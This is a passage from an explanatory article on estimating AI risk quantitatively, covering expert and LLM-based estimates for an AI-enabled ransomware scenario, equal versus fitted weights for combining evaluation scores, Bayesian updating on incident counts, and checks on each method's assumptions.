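| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
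| Keeping contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups with 200 attempts each would therefore carry out about 130 successful attacks a year. The study estimates that only about 30% of technically successful attacks lead to a ransom payment, which would leave about 38. (Its own calculation is more careful: it draws random values from the range for each factor many times and examines the distribution of the results.)

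The uncertainty of the product depends on whether the errors in its factors are related. The estimate is 0.08 successful attacks a year with every factor at its low value and about 8,500 with every factor at its high value, a roughly 100,000-fold difference. If the errors are independent, high and low values partly cancel out, and the top of the 90% range is roughly 130 times the bottom. More than half of this uncertainty (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number of criminal groups, which no AI benchmark measures.

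Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change these factors. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities was greater when the AI could solve harder tasks. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wide ranges, as they should, but others did not. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure.

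For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model with human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the human ones. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

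The results also describe expected annual losses instead of tail harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme outcomes are hard to estimate intuitively, and suggest modelling the tail of the damage distribution separately. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimated risk.

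In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine estimated probabilities with deterministic requirements, which rule out certain unacceptable events instead of estimating their likelihood. The researchers argue that AI needs both, but that developers cannot yet offer firm guarantees because they understand too little of how their AI systems work. They also propose that regulators require developers to model risks, have independent experts audit the risk models, and compare the results with limits set in advance.

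The main assumption behind expert estimates is that experts can translate test results into real-world probabilities. Controlled trials could check this for some steps by comparing how often people succeed with and without AI. If the results repeatedly fell outside the experts' ranges, their estimates for rarer events would deserve little trust. These trials can't be run with some attackers, such as a state's best hackers, or with AI models that don't exist yet.

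### Estimating fewer weights

The last approach relies less on incident data, which is scarce. An analyst can standardise the scores, reverse any for which a higher score means lower risk, and add them with equal weights instead of fitting a weight for each evaluation. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that such simple sums often predict as well as fitted formulas or better, if someone has chosen sensible variables and knows the direction of their effects.

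Equal weights are wrong whenever some evaluations matter more than others, but fitted weights contain random error. To compare the two, suppose that harm depends on p uncorrelated, standardised scores with true weights β₁, …, βₚ, and that other influences have variance σ². With n models, each fitted weight has a variance of about σ²/n, so the fitted weights add about pσ²/n to the squared forecast error. Equal weights require only one estimate, the common weight, and add about

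σ²/n + Σ(βⱼ − β̄)²,

where β̄ is the average true weight. Equal weights therefore forecast better when

Σ(βⱼ − β̄)² < (p − 1)σ²/n.

In other words, they win if the true weights differ from each other by less than the typical error in a fitted weight. Suppose there are ten evaluations with true weights spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, and σ² is 1:

| Number of models | Added error, fitted weights | Added error, equal weights |
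|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 220 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Although the largest true weight is three times the smallest, fitted weights are worse than equal weights until there are about 220 models. But if nine evaluations have a weight of 0.2 and the tenth has −0.2, fitted weights are better with about 63 models. Getting an evaluation's direction wrong can therefore matter more than ignoring large differences in importance. The direction is not always obvious, as with a test of over-refusal or a propensity that is harmful at both extremes.

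One compromise is to fix the signs of the weights and fit only their sizes. In the earlier example with two models and two scores, weights of −3 and 6 fitted the harm perfectly ($9 million for Model A and none for Model B). If neither weight can be negative, the best fit is 0 and 3.6, which predicts $7.2 million for Model A and $3.6 million for Model B. The worse fit is useful because it shows that, if the assumed signs are right, the scores do not fully explain the harm.

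Bayesian methods let the analyst start from a belief about the index and update it as incidents occur. Suppose the analyst considers two possibilities. If the index works, severe incidents have a probability of 5% per quarter for high-index models and 1% for the others. If it is useless, the probability is 3% for both. The records cover 60 model-quarters in each group and contain three severe incidents, all in the high-index group. These data are more probable if the index works, by a factor of

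(0.05/0.03)³ × (0.95/0.97)⁵⁷ × (0.99/0.97)⁶⁰ = 4.8.

The three terms come from the three incidents, the 57 high-index quarters without one, and the 60 low-index quarters without one. Multiplying the prior odds by 4.8 gives the new odds:

| Belief that the index works, before | After |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 95% |

All three analysts should become more confident in the index, but three incidents are too few to make them agree. A sceptic still has reason to doubt it, while someone who already trusted it is now almost certain.

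Expert estimates can also serve as starting beliefs about incident rates. Suppose experts expect severe incidents in 2% of model-quarters, and are as confident as if they had seen 2 in 100. After 3 incidents in 60 new model-quarters, the combined record is 5 in 160, so the estimate rises to 3.1%. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the probability of five or more incidents in those 60 model-quarters would be below 1%, so that many incidents would be strong evidence against the experts' estimate.

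### How each assumption could fail

| Approach | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rare outputs | Test queries resemble those in use | Forecasts from one month's queries fail in the next month |
| Simulations | Models rank the same on simulated failures and severe harm | Rankings agree less as severity increases |
| Near misses | The ratio of near misses to incidents is the same for every model | The ratio differs between developers |
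| Expert estimates | Experts can translate test results into real-world probabilities | Results of controlled trials fall outside the experts' ranges |
| Equal weights or fixed signs | The evaluations matter about equally, or at least in known directions | Freely fitted weights forecast better on new models |
| Prior beliefs | The starting belief is roughly right and not overconfident | Incident counts that the belief made very improbable |

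Most of these checks can use data on frequent events, so researchers can run them before a disaster happens. Passing them makes an assumption more plausible for severe harm but cannot confirm it, because the relationship may change for rare, extreme events.

As with averaged scores, agreement between approaches means little if they share errors. Experts, for example, may base their estimates on the same benchmark scores that make up the index. In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods whose weaknesses are independent.
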